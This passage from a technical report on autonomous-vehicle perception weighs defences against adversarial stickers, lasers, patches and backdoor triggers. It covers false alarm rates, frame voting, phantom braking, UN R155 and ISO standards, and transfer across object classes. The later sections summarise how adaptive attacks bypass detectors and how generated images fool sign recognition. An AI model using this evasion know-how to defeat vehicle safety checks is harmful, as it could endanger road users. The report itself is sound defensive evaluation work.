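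A second set of clean drives shows whether the false alarm rate holds on other roads. If the defence raises $r$ false alarms an hour on average, the chance of driving $T$ hours without one is $e^{-rT}$, which falls to 5% when $rT$ is about 3. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 61 hours, engineers need about 180 hours without a false alarm. Those hours have to cover different roads, because driving past the same rusty sign ten times tests the defence on only one sign.

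The recordings should include the scenes most likely to cause false alarms:

- night driving, with brake lights, traffic lights, ambulance lights and signs lit by headlights
- low sun, reflections from wet roads, fog and tunnel exits
- dirty, faded, bent or rusty signs, and signs with harmless stickers or leaves in front of them
- hard-edged shadows, roadside adverts and roadworks

Existing driver-assistance systems have trouble with several of these. Truck drivers have told US regulators about automatic braking at overpass shadows and at guardrails on bends, according to *NHTSA*, an article in the trucking magazine Land Line. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that current braking systems also have trouble in low light.

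A single threshold may not suit both day and night. The infrared speckle detector described earlier flagged more than twice as many clean images at night as by day. Engineers could use daytime and night-time recordings to set separate thresholds, and the car could choose between them based on the camera's exposure setting.

### Voting over several frames

Instead of reacting to one flagged frame, the car can wait until the check has flagged three of the last five. If each frame has a chance $p$ of being flagged and the frames are independent, the chance of an alarm in a five-frame window is

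$$P=10p^3(1-p)^2+5p^4(1-p)+p^5$$

A detection rate of 75% per frame becomes about 90% per window, and a false alarm rate of 1% per frame becomes about 1 in 100,000 per window. Because a new window ends at every frame, that still leaves about one false alarm an hour.

The alarm can be raised at the third flagged frame at the earliest, two frame intervals (67 ms) after the first. At 50 km/h, the car travels 93 cm in that time. At the stop sign, this wait may not add to the total delay, because the delay budget already includes the time the tracker needs for five detections, and the vote can use the same five frames.

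But successive frames show nearly the same picture, so their errors are not independent. A rusty sign that triggers the check in one frame will probably trigger it in the next. Suppose a tenth of the false alarms come from signs that trigger the check in every frame. Voting can't remove these, so the false alarm rate falls only to about 0.1%, which is 100 times the rate for independent frames. The check can also miss the same attack in frame after frame.

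Kaur and colleagues tested voting in a system called VisionGuard\*, which is unrelated to the VisionGuard by Han and colleagues that monitors the car's motion. VisionGuard\* applies the brightness check to each frame and raises an alarm if at least half of the recent frames were suspicious. Kaur and colleagues filmed clean signs and signs with attack stickers by day, using a phone at 30 frames a second. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average and began about 15 m from the sign. The table shows false alarm and detection rates calculated from their accuracy figures for the first classifier.

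| Sign | Measure | Single frame | With 3 earlier frames | With 10 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | False alarm rate | 12.6% | 11.0% | 11.4% | 9.6% |
| Stop | Detection rate | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| 35 mph | False alarm rate | 14.6% | 12.8% | 12.6% | 4.2% |
| 35 mph | Detection rate | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Give way | False alarm rate | 7.4% | 5.0% | 3.0% | 0% |
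| Give way | Detection rate | 86.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% |

Using ten earlier frames cut the false alarm rate for stop signs only from 12.6% to 11.4%. If errors were independent between frames, the rate would have fallen below 1%. The larger gains needed 30 earlier frames, or one second of video, but the car approaching the stop sign has only about 22. The averages for clean signs come from five videos per sign, so one difficult video can change them a lot.

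Kaur and colleagues also derived a window length that guarantees an improvement when errors are independent. If the single-frame detector is right with probability $\hat{p}$, above one half, the number of frames $L$ has to satisfy

$$L>\frac{2\left[\ln 2-\ln(1-\hat{p})\right]}{(2\hat{p}-1)^2}$$

The formula gives 10 frames for a detector that is right 90% of the time and 81 frames, or 2.7 seconds, for one that is right 60% of the time. A figure caption in the paper gives half these values, which doesn't match the formula. Shorter windows can also help. For example, the formula gives 17 frames for a detector that is right 75% of the time, but the vote over five frames raised the detection rate to 90%.

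Voting across frames makes a detector worse if it is wrong more often than right on single frames. A method designed for digital noise correctly flagged 34% of single frames of the attacked 35 mph sign. This fell to 26.6% when the vote included 30 earlier frames, and to 11.2% when it included the whole video.

The brightness check took 18 ms per image on a server processor, and the vote took about 0.01 ms. Together they would fit the 43 ms budget if the car's computer were as fast. The researchers assumed that a tracker had correctly linked the images of each sign, and they used only frames in which a detector had found the sign. This kind of voting therefore can't reveal a sign that an attack hides from the detector throughout the approach.

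### Choosing what the car does after an alarm

| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Weakness in a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the image and continue | A slightly worse image | The repair may hide or invent a digit |
| Ignore the camera for that object | The car may disregard a real sign | No help if the attack has hidden the object |
| Use the map or other sensors | Small, if they are right | The map may be old, and radar can't read signs |
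| Warn the driver | A distraction, and less trust in later warnings | The driver may not react in time |
| Slow down | Risk of a collision from behind | The car still doesn't know what is there |

Repairing a frame has little downside, so it can use a low threshold, provided the extra computing time fits within the allowed delay. Braking needs much stronger evidence. Engineers can therefore set a separate threshold for each response, or repair after one flagged frame and slow down only after a vote across several frames.

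Ignoring the camera is safe only if its reading would have made the car less cautious. If the camera reads 80 on a sign that the check has flagged, the car can keep to its current limit of 50. But ignoring a flagged stop sign or pedestrian could be fatal. The car could instead act on the more cautious reading, but then an attacker can make it stop by planting a false sign.

Checking alarms against a map can reduce unnecessary braking. Suppose the map matches the camera's reading on 95% of clean signs. If the car slows down only when the input check raises an alarm and the map doesn't match, one false alarm an hour becomes one unnecessary slowdown every 20 hours, as long as false alarms and map mismatches are unrelated. Temporary roadwork signs would break that assumption, because they may both look unusual and be missing from the map.

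Other sensors can also be wrong. Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo* describes a recall of more than 6,000 trucks whose radar software could revert to a default setting for the radar's position. Vehicles in the left lane then appeared to be in the truck's own lane, which could make the truck brake.

A warning to the driver comes too late for a nearby stop sign. Lin and colleagues reported that drivers typically need 2.2 seconds to reach full braking, and a car at 50 km/h travels 31 m in that time. Early warnings about the camera's general condition are more useful. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, reviewed crashes involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving system in glare and airborne obscurants such as dust. The system either did not detect the poor visibility or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

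Slowing down gently gives the car more time, since the delay budget at the stop sign more than doubles when speed drops from 50 to 49 km/h. Losing that 1 km/h takes about half a second at 0.5 m/s². The car would have to start slowing before it came within 20 m of the sign, because braking begins only 360 ms after that point.

### The cost of braking for nothing

Drivers call unnecessary braking "phantom braking". NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an investigation into 695,000 Tesla cars, of which about 25,900, or one in 27, had reports of the problem. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at motorway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. Most pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

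The mildest combination, 10 mph over three seconds, is a deceleration of about 0.15 g. Under the US emergency braking standard, published in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), automatic braking counts as having begun at that level, so engineers could use it to count false braking events in their own recordings. The harshest combination, 20 mph in one second, is about 0.9 g. In the 850 ms that an unsuspecting driver behind needs to react, the gap would shrink by about half a metre in the mildest case and 3 m in the harshest.

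NHTSA found no collisions among the Tesla reports and closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said the closure did not rule out a defect. Reports fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025, after Tesla changed the software.

Other cases had worse outcomes. In an investigation of Honda CR-V and Accord models, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be linked to unexpected emergency braking. The investigation covered around 3 million vehicles, according to Carrier Management (2024). NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes 475 reports about two other Honda models, including three reports alleging a crash. Many owners complained that dealers couldn't reproduce the fault or called it normal operation. Land Line reports that a separate investigation of Freightliner and Western Star trucks had 24 crash reports, one involving a death.

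These figures come from complaints, which may include mistaken reports and miss unreported incidents. They also cover braking systems without an attack detector, so a defence that brakes on its own alarms would add to them. At one false alarm an hour, a car driven 300 hours a year would brake unnecessarily 300 times. A limit of one false braking event in 15 years would mean one in 4,500 hours. By the calculation above, engineers would need 13,500 hours of clean driving without an event to demonstrate that rate, which 100 test cars driving eight hours a day could cover in 17 days.

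### What the rules ask for

UN Regulation 155 sets the cybersecurity conditions for approving a vehicle type in the countries that apply it. The current text (Official Journal of the European Union, *UN Regulation No. 155*, 2025) requires the manufacturer to assess the risks to the vehicle, add proportionate protections and test them before approval. The vehicle must also detect and prevent attacks, help the manufacturer monitor them, and record enough data to investigate them afterwards.

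It is less clear whether a sticker on a road sign counts as an attack under the regulation. The regulation's list of threats includes manipulating the information a sensor collects, but the example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. The prescribed protection is to prevent and detect unauthorised access, which wouldn't stop anyone from putting a sticker on a sign. However, manufacturers must also consider any other relevant risk, and the regulation lists comparing data from different sources as a possible protection against sensor manipulation, which supports checking an alarm against the map.

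The regulation sets no minimum detection rate, maximum false alarm rate or delay limit. The manufacturer has to justify its own figures, and the approval authority tests a sample of the protections on a vehicle. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report new attacks and confirm that its protections still work. Stored alarm frames would help, because staff could check whether a sign that several cars had flagged was attacked or merely rusty. The monitoring has to respect the privacy rights of owners and drivers.

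Changing the threshold after approval may also require the manufacturer to notify the authority, which must be told of any modification that affects the vehicle's cybersecurity performance. A separate regulation, No. 156, covers software updates, according to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*. A carmaker that buys the defence from a supplier still has to manage supplier-related risks itself. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a UN working group was discussing in May 2026 how far Regulation 155 should apply to separately approved components.

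ISO 26262, an international standard rather than a law, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how easily the driver could control it. A higher rating requires stricter development and testing. Unwanted braking would be one such hazard for a defence that can trigger the brakes. A defence that shares a processor with the perception network must also not disrupt the network, for example by using up its computing time.

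Software that works as designed but mistakes a rusty sign for an attack has not malfunctioned under ISO 26262. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards caused by the limits of a correctly working system. Under ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024 for AI components in vehicles, developers should define safety requirements for those components, justify the data used to train and test them, and monitor them in operation. For a learned defence such as NutNet, that data would include the clean drives used to set the threshold.

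## Testing a defence tuned on traffic signs on other objects

Engineers may also rely on a defence tuned on traffic signs for other objects. Suppose they train the defence and set its alarm threshold on signs, then keep both fixed. The defence transfers to other object classes if its detection rate and false alarm rate stay the same for lorries, pedestrians and traffic lights.

A defence tuned on traffic signs has to keep both its detection rate and its false alarm rate on other objects. If it still flags 75% of attacks on traffic lights but its false alarm rate rises from 1% to 10%, it would raise about 120 false alarms while the car waits 40 seconds at a red light.

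### Why the object behind the attack matters

There are reasonable grounds to expect a defence tuned on traffic signs to work on other objects. Many input-level defences respond to the mark an attack leaves, and a laser beam is bright and strongly coloured on most objects. *AntiStyler* masks pixels with a "random" style typical of adversarial patches, which a patch can have on a coat as well as on a sign. A polariser filters light only by the direction in which its waves oscillate.

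However, software has to separate the mark from its background, and a sign is an unusually simple background. It is flat, has a standard shape and a clear border, and uses a few saturated colours, so a beam across it stays straight and evenly lit. On a car, the same beam bends with the bodywork, breaks at the edge of a window and may reflect off polished paint as a second bright spot. A pedestrian's dark coat absorbs much of the light, so the mark has less contrast. As described earlier, a traffic light can also set off a laser check when there is no attack.

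The size of the object also matters. The laser marks that Chi and Msahli studied covered a large part of the image. A beam 10 cm wide covers 13% of a crop around a 75 cm sign, but only about 3% of a crop around the rear of a lorry 3.5 m high. A check that ignores marks covering less than 5% of the crop would flag the beam on the sign but miss it on the lorry.

NutNet, the defence that rebuilds an image block by block, has a similar problem. In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) divided images of 416 by 416 pixels into blocks of 13 by 13, because the smallest effective patches in earlier attacks were about 1/30 of the image height. These blocks are smaller than the 32 by 32 pixels in the earlier example, so NutNet should find small patches more easily than that example suggests. But a square patch must still be at least 25 pixels wide to be sure of covering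 a whole block.

In the digital tests of attacks that hide a particular object, the patch was usually a fifth as long as the diagonal of the object's bounding box. With a camera that has a 60-degree field of view and frames shrunk from 1,920 to 416 pixels wide, such a patch reaches 25 pixels at about 3 m on a 75 cm sign, 5 m on a pedestrian and 12 m on the rear of a lorry. NutNet may also react to partly covered blocks, so it could work from further away, but the same settings would still work at about four times the distance on a lorry as on a sign.

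A defence tuned on cropped signs can't help when an attack hides a pedestrian or vehicle from the detector, so it needs to be tested on full frames, with the detector running, before anyone relies on it for pedestrians.

### Laser defences on other objects

Chi and Msahli provide the most direct comparison. Laser Guard filtered out about 70% to 75% of attacked street signs and 80% of attacked images of other objects, and they conclude that it extends well to other objects. Their headline figures don't show which other objects they tested, how many images of each they used, or whether the settings stayed the same.

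Each of these details could change what the 80% means for a car. The original laser beam attack used a banana and a conch shell as well as a stop sign, so the "other objects" may not be things found on a road. If the researchers adjusted the preprocessing for the new objects, the result shows what retuning can achieve but doesn't test whether the defence works on new objects without it. The comparison also lacks a false alarm rate for each group.

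The number of images determines whether 80% is really better than 75%. For detection rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ measured on $n_1$ and $n_2$ images, the difference in standard errors (the typical size of a chance difference) is

$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\dfrac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n_1}+\dfrac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n_2}}}$$

With 1,000 images in each group, the standard error is 1.9 percentage points, and chance alone would produce a five-point gap in fewer than one test in 100. With 100 images in each group, the standard error is 5.9 points, and chance would produce a gap that large in about 40% of tests. A five-point gap reaches two standard errors at about 560 images in each group. Chi and Msahli's collection contains thousands of attacked images, so the gap could be real if the groups are fairly equal in size.

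The formula also assumes that the images are independent. If 1,000 images consist of 20 frames of each of 50 objects, and frames of the same object have a correlation of 0.5, they carry about as much information as 95 independent images. The gap between 75% and 80% would again be less than one standard error.

If the gap is real, the colours of signs may explain it. A red beam has little contrast on a red stop sign and much more on a grey or brown object. Engineers could check this by comparing detection rates for each combination of beam colour and object colour.

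Zhang and colleagues tested Laser Shield, the polariser, on one object other than a sign, a white car. In their road test, the laser made the classifier label the car "spotlight", a stop sign "analog clock" and a bicycle lane sign "balloon". With the polariser in place, the classifier labelled the car "minivan" and both signs "street sign". Using LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image led to a classifier's answer, they found the beam among the decisive parts when the answer was wrong but not when it was right.

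The LIME result supports the idea that the polariser removes the cause of the error for any object. But a test on a single car is very weak evidence, since a filter that worked on only half of all cars would pass it half the time. The 300 laboratory images show only signs, and Zhang and colleagues leave vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights for future work.

A polariser has no threshold tuned on signs, so its performance should drop less than Laser Guard's on a new object, but the surface could still make a difference. Bare metal largely preserves the direction in which laser light oscillates, while fabric and matt paint scatter the light and mix the directions, so the polariser can no longer block most of it. A pedestrian in a wool coat might therefore be harder to protect than a car. Engineers could check this cheaply by shining a laser on samples of cloth, paint and sign material and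 measuring how much of the reflected light the polariser removes. Tests on whole pedestrians should use mannequins, because the 200 mW lasers in the laboratory tests can injure people's eyes.

### One method on faces, signs and animals

Li, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested *NTD*, a defence against backdoor triggers, on three very different kinds of object. After the car's classifier labels an image, NTD picks a few clean stored images with that label. A second network turns each of these images, and the new one, into a list of numbers. If a trigger makes the classifier call a cow an elephant, the cow's list should have little similarity to the stored elephants' lists, because the second network doesn't contain the same backdoor. NTD raises an alarm when the similarity is below a threshold. TED++, a later defence described above, makes a similar comparison inside the classifier itself.

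With one threshold for all faces, NTD missed 1.9% of triggered images and flagged 0.7% of clean ones. On Chinese traffic signs it missed 3.5% and flagged 3.9%, and on animals both rates were around 5%. Each task had its own second network and a threshold chosen using images from that task. The sign network had learned German traffic signs, and the animal network had learned everyday photographs. The tests show that engineers can rebuild NTD for a new kind of object, but not that a version tuned on traffic signs works on other objects.

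The published thresholds give a rough idea of what would happen if the threshold tuned on signs were used on other objects. The sign threshold was about 0.50, on a scale where 1 means identical. In a separate test on five animal classes, Li and colleagues chose thresholds to flag a fifth of clean images, and these lay between 0.35 and 0.44. A threshold of 0.50 would therefore flag more than a fifth of the clean images in all five classes. The comparison is approximate because it keeps the animal network and its 20 stored images per check, while the sign tests used as few as three.

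Even among signs, a single threshold gave very uneven results across classes, as the table shows for some of them. Sign 037 is one of the Chinese signs that look less like German ones.

| Class | Threshold | Clean images flagged | Triggered images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign 002 | Shared by all signs | 0.0% | 9.0% |
| Sign 024 | Shared by all signs | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Sign 037 | Shared by all signs | 22.4% | 8.9% |
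| Sign 037 | Its own | 10.2% | 11.5% |
| Elephant | Its own | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Dog | Its own | 6.7% | 23.5% |

A car that often passed sign 037 would have a false alarm rate far above the 3.9% average. Giving the sign its own threshold halved its false alarm rate but raised the share of missed triggers. The dog result is worse because dogs differ a lot from each other and share features with horses, cattle and sheep. When images within a class are hardly more alike than images from different classes, no threshold separates the two well. Pedestrians and vehicles could cause the same difficulty, since two pedestrians can look less alike than two stop signs.

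With separate thresholds, NTD also did better on sign types that resemble German signs, missing 1.2% of triggered images on average for the four listed types that do and 6.6% for the nine that don't. Cropping the signs more tightly to remove background reduced the misses for sign 043 from 7.1% to 2.9%, but raised them for sign 012 from 4.1% to 29.3%, probably because it cut off part of the sign. Because preprocessing that suits one class can harm another, engineers need to keep it fixed in a transfer test.

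These results come from images with one of two small triggers, and the tests assume that the classifier always gave the attacker's chosen label. NTD took 58 ms per animal image on a laptop, 15 ms over the acceptable delay for the car approaching the stop sign. The second network can run in parallel with the classifier, so the added delay could be shorter.

### Patch defences on unfamiliar patches

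NutNet trains on clean images, some with added blocks of random noise, so it sees no adversarial patches during training. Lin and colleagues argue that defences trained on one type of patch do badly on others, and are hard to move between tasks for the same reason. They point out that PatchZero, which its developers claim protects several tasks, uses a different patch-finding network for each.

NutNet was tested with six detectors on four image collections, including KITTI, the driving recordings that the LiDAR researchers used. With the defence, average precision (AP) under hiding attacks rose from 49.3 to 72.6. Under appearing attacks, AP for the false objects fell from 80.1 to 2.0. Performance on clean images dropped by 0.4%. These overall figures are not broken down by object class, so a good average could mask poor results for vehicles or cyclists.

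In the benchmark by Zheng and colleagues, NutNet lost 3.3 points on clean images of people, far more than its developers, Lin and colleagues, reported. The speed results also disagree: Lin and colleagues report 8% more computing time, while Zheng and colleagues measured 71 ms per image. The tests used different detectors and many different images, so it isn't clear which change caused the discrepancies. A carmaker's own results will probably differ from both.

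*NAPGuard* reports results for 25 patches made with eight attack methods. The researchers trained an ordinary YOLOv5 detector to find patches, then sorted the test images into three levels by how well it detected them. The ordinary detector's AP was 94.8 on the easiest level, 62.9 on the middle one and 27.1 on the hardest. NAPGuard scored about 84 on the middle level and 88 on the hardest. Its results by attack method ranged from 69.5 for AdvTshirt to 98.7 for the natural-looking DM-NAP patches.

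That near-perfect result for DM-NAP did not hold for new patches that Zheng and colleagues made with the same method and optimised against a range of detectors. NAPGuard's masks overlapped those patches by only 35%, and the AP for people rose by 2.8 points. The two tests use different measures, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a good score on a few patches from one method is weak evidence of how a defence will perform on others from the same method.

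To test whether such failures come from too little variety in the training data, Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on 60% of their 94,000 images and tested them on the rest. They left two attack methods, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, out of the training data. The table shows the AP for people before and after retraining, with a single average for the five attacks in the training data.

| Defence | Five attacks in the training data | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
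|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 61.0 → 73.9 | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Ad-YOLO | 67.6 → 74.2 | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 76.2 → 85.6 | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

The paper's headline improvement of 15.09% is the mean gain in percentage points over the 21 combinations of defence and attack. The gain was 9.6 points on the attacks in the training data and 28.7 on the two that were left out. SAC's jump from 4.2 to 71.3 on one attack accounts for a lot of the gain, and without it the overall gain is 12.5 points.

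The gains on unfamiliar patches are encouraging because they suggest that varied training data helps a defence generalise beyond the patches it was trained on. But the gains were uneven, and Ad-YOLO improved by only 4 points on AdvCloak. Retrained NAPGuard also scored about 14 points lower on the two unfamiliar attacks than on the other five, so new types of patch remain harder to defend against even after broad training.

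The retraining tests all measured how well the detector found people, so the 15.09 points do not measure how much varied patches would help a defence protect signs. Training on varied objects might similarly improve transfer across classes, but testing this would take a separate experiment.

### Four changes that studies often make together

When a defence does worse in a new test, the likely causes are a change in the object class, the attack, the perception network, or the camera or image collection. Any of the last three can shift the results by as much as the difference between object classes that engineers want to measure.

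Changing only the attack made a difference of about 14 points for retrained NAPGuard. Changing the perception network can make a larger difference. In the benchmark, where the protected class was always people, NAPGuard's average AP ranged from 57.8 to 88.5 depending on the detector, and NutNet's ranged from 63.7 to 86.8. Part of this spread comes from the attacks, because the patches were optimised separately for each detector. Results also varied with the images, as PAD did well on the digital test set but badly on phone photographs. IBD-PSC raised far more false alarms on traffic signs than on everyday photographs, but that comparison changed both the objects and the image collection.

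| Comparison | What changed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Laser Shield, from laboratory signs to a parked car | Object, light, surroundings | Type of attack, classifier, method |
| NTD, from signs to animals | Object, images, second network, threshold | Method, type of trigger |
| NutNet, from its developers' tests to the benchmark | Detectors, patches, some of the images | Method, people among the protected objects |
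| Retrained NAPGuard, from familiar to unfamiliar patches | Attack | Protected class, image collections, trained weights |

Only the last comparison changes a single factor, the attack, so none of them isolates the effect of object class. The road tests of the LiDAR defence on an SUV and a van came closer, but its training data included both vehicle types.

The effects of the attack and the object are also hard to separate, because attackers use different methods on different objects. A few stickers are enough for a sign, while a coat or car can be covered in the full-surface textures that *PBCAT* describes. If a sign defence fails on a fully covered car, the cause could be either the new object or the new attack.

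Engineers can separate the effect of the object class from the effect of the attack by first running the same attack on every class, with the same laser at the same distance or the same patch scaled to the same proportion of the object's size. They can add textures and other class-specific attacks in a second round. The number of patches should also stay fixed. With YOLOv3 and the same type of patch, NAPGuard's AP fell from 87.4 with one patch to 83.1 with three, even though the protected class was people in both cases.

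### Holding out one class at a time

To test transfer, engineers first freeze everything they could adjust, including the weights, the alarm threshold, the crop and the block size. For a defence with a few simple rules, such as Laser Guard, they can set the threshold on signs and then run the check on every other class.

To test a learned defence, engineers can divide objects into six classes, such as signs, cars, lorries, pedestrians, cyclists and traffic lights, then train the defence on five and test it on the sixth. They repeat this until each class has been left out once, which takes six training runs. They would then train the defence used in the car on all six classes. The results on the left-out classes indicate how it might cope with objects missing from its training, such as a horse or a mattress that has fallen off a van.

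Detection rates are comparable across classes only when every class has the same false alarm rate. It helps to measure each class twice, first with the threshold tuned on signs and then with a threshold reset to match the false alarm rate on signs. The figures in this table are invented to show how the results could look.

| Class | False alarms, sign threshold | Detection, sign threshold | Detection, reset to 1% false alarms |
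|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| Lorries | 0.2% | 58% | 70% |
| Pedestrians | 1% | 52% | 52% |
| Traffic lights | 14% | 88% | 31% |

Traffic lights seem to have the best detection rate at the sign threshold, but only because the check flags so many of them. When the threshold is set for a 1% false alarm rate, they have the worst. Lorries mostly need a lower threshold, which the car can apply if the detector has already labelled the object correctly. A new threshold won't help pedestrians, so the engineers would have to retrain the defence or choose another one. The average detection rate over the four classes is 68%, which hides all three problems.

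Basing the threshold on the detector's label is risky because an attack may have changed the label. If a laser makes the detector label a lorry as a traffic light, the check would use the traffic light's stricter threshold and might miss the attack. Engineers can avoid this by basing the threshold on something the attack is less likely to affect, such as the object's size measured by LiDAR.

A test with too few images can make a defence seem to work on other objects when it doesn't. Suppose it flags 75 of 100 attacked signs and 70 of 100 attacked pedestrians. The difference is less than one standard error, but the true drop could be as large as 17 points. Engineers should decide in advance how large a drop they can accept, and collect enough images to rule out a larger one. To show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate on traffic lights is below 1%, they also need clean images of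 about 300 different lights with no false alarms.

For hiding attacks, the average precision (AP) for each class is more useful than the detection rate, and it should be measured with and without the defence on both clean and attacked recordings. Engineers should also report results for each class by distance, since a check may work on a lorry at 12 m but on a sign only at 3 m, and the car needs about 15 m to brake from 50 km/h.

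## Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

Most of the detection rates described so far come from attacks whose designers did not account for the defence. An attacker who knows how the defence works can redesign the sticker, switch to another kind of light, or try to overrun the defence's time limit. If none of that helps, the attacker can still use the old attack, which works as well as before. A result measured on old attacks is therefore an upper bound on the car's protection.

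An adaptive attack has to fool the network and avoid the alarm at once. For an attack $a$, the success rate against the protected car is

$$s(a)=P(\text{network wrong and no alarm}\mid a)$$

Suppose an old sticker fools the network on 90 of 100 signs and the defence flags 85 of those 90, so five attacks get through. A redesigned sticker might fool the network on only 60 signs, but if the defence flags just ten of those, 50 attacks get through, ten times as many as before.

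*AntiStyler* reports the same trade-off for its defence, which masks pixels with a random style. Against ordinary square patches, the detector scored 23.9 without the defence and 39.5 with it. Against patches that blend into the background, it scored 30.3 without the defence and 36.5 with it. The blended patches did less harm to the undefended detector but slightly more to the defended one.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is complete. If engineers change the defence after a failed test, they need a new attack, because rerunning the old one can only show that they have fixed the weakness they already knew about.

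### How detectors failed and the standard changed

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, attacked ten detectors from seven papers, using small images of handwritten digits and everyday objects. None of the detectors withstood an attacker who knew about it. One was a classifier with an extra class for adversarial examples. On the digits, it flagged 98.5% of the attacks that didn't take it into account. When Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that did, every attack succeeded, and they had to alter the images only about 10% more.

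Another detector ran the network many times with random parts switched off and raised an alarm if the answers varied too much. It still caught 60% of the images from the first attack designed against it, but a revised attack succeeded on 98%. If the researchers had stopped after the first attack, the detector would have looked robust. It was still the best of the ten, because attacks on the everyday photographs had to alter them about five times as much, though people couldn't see the change.

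Keeping such a defence secret may not help much. Carlini and Wagner also built attacks on their own copy of the random detector's network, trained on different data. 90% of these attacks also worked on the original, rising to 98% when the attacks altered the digits 15% more. A carmaker's secret is harder to keep, since anyone can buy the car and experiment on it.

These attackers could change every pixel, which is not possible with a sticker or a laser. The results are still a warning for defences such as SAC and NAPGuard, because the least effective detectors of the ten also used a neural network to spot attacks.

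By 2020, researchers were testing nearly all new defences against adaptive attacks, up from almost none in 2017 and a third in 2018. But in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past all thirteen recent defences they examined from leading machine learning conferences, although almost all the developers had run adaptive tests. A common mistake was to reuse an attack that had beaten an earlier defence without adjusting it to the new one. How much a published adaptive test shows therefore depends on how much effort went into the attack.

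*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) describes a way to check whether an attack is strong enough to test a defence. Testers plant adversarial examples that they know will fool the defended network, then see whether their attack finds them. If it doesn't, its failure to find others is weak evidence that the defence works. The paper estimates that this check could have exposed 11 of 13 weak evaluations in peer-reviewed work.

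Researchers still use fixed attacks in tests. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles*, from August 2026, generates its attacks against fixed models and uses the same attacks on every method it compares. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how well any of the methods would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

### The adaptive tests in the patch benchmark

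Zheng and colleagues ran adaptive attacks in their benchmark of patch defences. The developers of only five of the ten defences analysed had discussed such attacks in their papers. Zheng and colleagues repeated the developers' attacks for those five and designed their own for the others.

Three of the defences in the table were also tested in the benchmark. LGS smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Zmask checks for unusually strong signals inside the detector, and Jedi checks for regions with high entropy, where pixels are hard to predict.

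| Defence | Result against adaptive attacks | Explanation by Zheng and colleagues | Who designed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Easily bypassed | Attackers can use its gradients | SAC's developers |
| NAPGuard, Ad-YOLO | Affected | Attackers can use their gradients | Zheng and colleagues |
| LGS | More easily bypassed | Only some patches have the sharp pixel changes it looks for | Zheng and colleagues |
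| NutNet | More affected than DIFFender | It lacks DIFFender's randomness | NutNet's developers |
| DIFFender | Less affected | Its diffusion model behaves randomly | DIFFender's developers |
| PAD | Largely unaffected | It uses a complex model, and its gradients are hard to use | Zheng and colleagues |
| Zmask, Jedi | Attacks ineffective | A patch without the telltale property does less harm | Each defence's developers |

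The evidence for PAD's robustness is weaker than it looks. Zheng and colleagues couldn't compute gradients through PAD, so their adaptive attack only made the patch resemble its surroundings. Tramèr and colleagues describe a standard way of approximating missing gradients, which has defeated other defences that seemed safe because their gradients were unavailable. PAD may be robust, but a stronger attack might still defeat it.

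Randomness is a better reason for confidence, but it mainly makes an attack take more effort, as it did with the random detector in 2017. *AdROD*, which changes the detector and so isn't an input-level defence, is a recent example from driving. It generates several versions of the detector, so a patch has to hide an object from all of them. It also picks out objects on which the versions disagree. *AdROD* (2026) reports that attackers who also tried to evade this check did no better. The same tests confirmed that the adaptive patches still hid objects from the base model. Without that confirmation, a low success rate could mean that the patches were bad.

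The explanation for Zmask and Jedi is the most convincing because, if strong signals inside the detector make a patch work, an attacker can't remove them without weakening the patch. But neither defence was strong even against the ordinary patches. Average precision (AP) for people was 56.7 with Zmask and 58.9 with Jedi, compared with 75.9 with NAPGuard. With one detector, AP fell to 6.4 with Zmask.

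The four defences that held up best are all slower than SAC, which already exceeded the delay budget, so none of them is ready for use in the car at the stop sign.

The guarantee of a certified defence holds even against an attacker who knows the defence, as long as the patches stay within the assumed number and size. Zheng and colleagues tested ObjectSeeker, a certified defence for object detectors, against one kind of hiding patch. With YOLOv3, the AP for people was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker and 87.4 with NutNet. ObjectSeeker therefore scored 18 points lower than NutNet, which has no such guarantee, on an attack that wasn't adaptive. ObjectSeeker is also slow, taking 4.2 seconds per image in the tests for *AntiStyler*.

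### Generated pictures that a car reads as signs

A new attack can defeat a defence that it wasn't designed to beat. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents DiffSign, an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures that look like graffiti or adverts but are recognised by a car as a stop sign or a speed limit. In a survey of 121 people, only 21% thought the pictures showed a real sign of that type.

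The researchers report results for four simple filters that transform every image, including bit-depth reduction. At strong settings, every filter except bit-depth reduction weakened the attack, but some attacks still succeeded and detection on clean images got worse. The researchers concluded that the filters weren't practical for a car.

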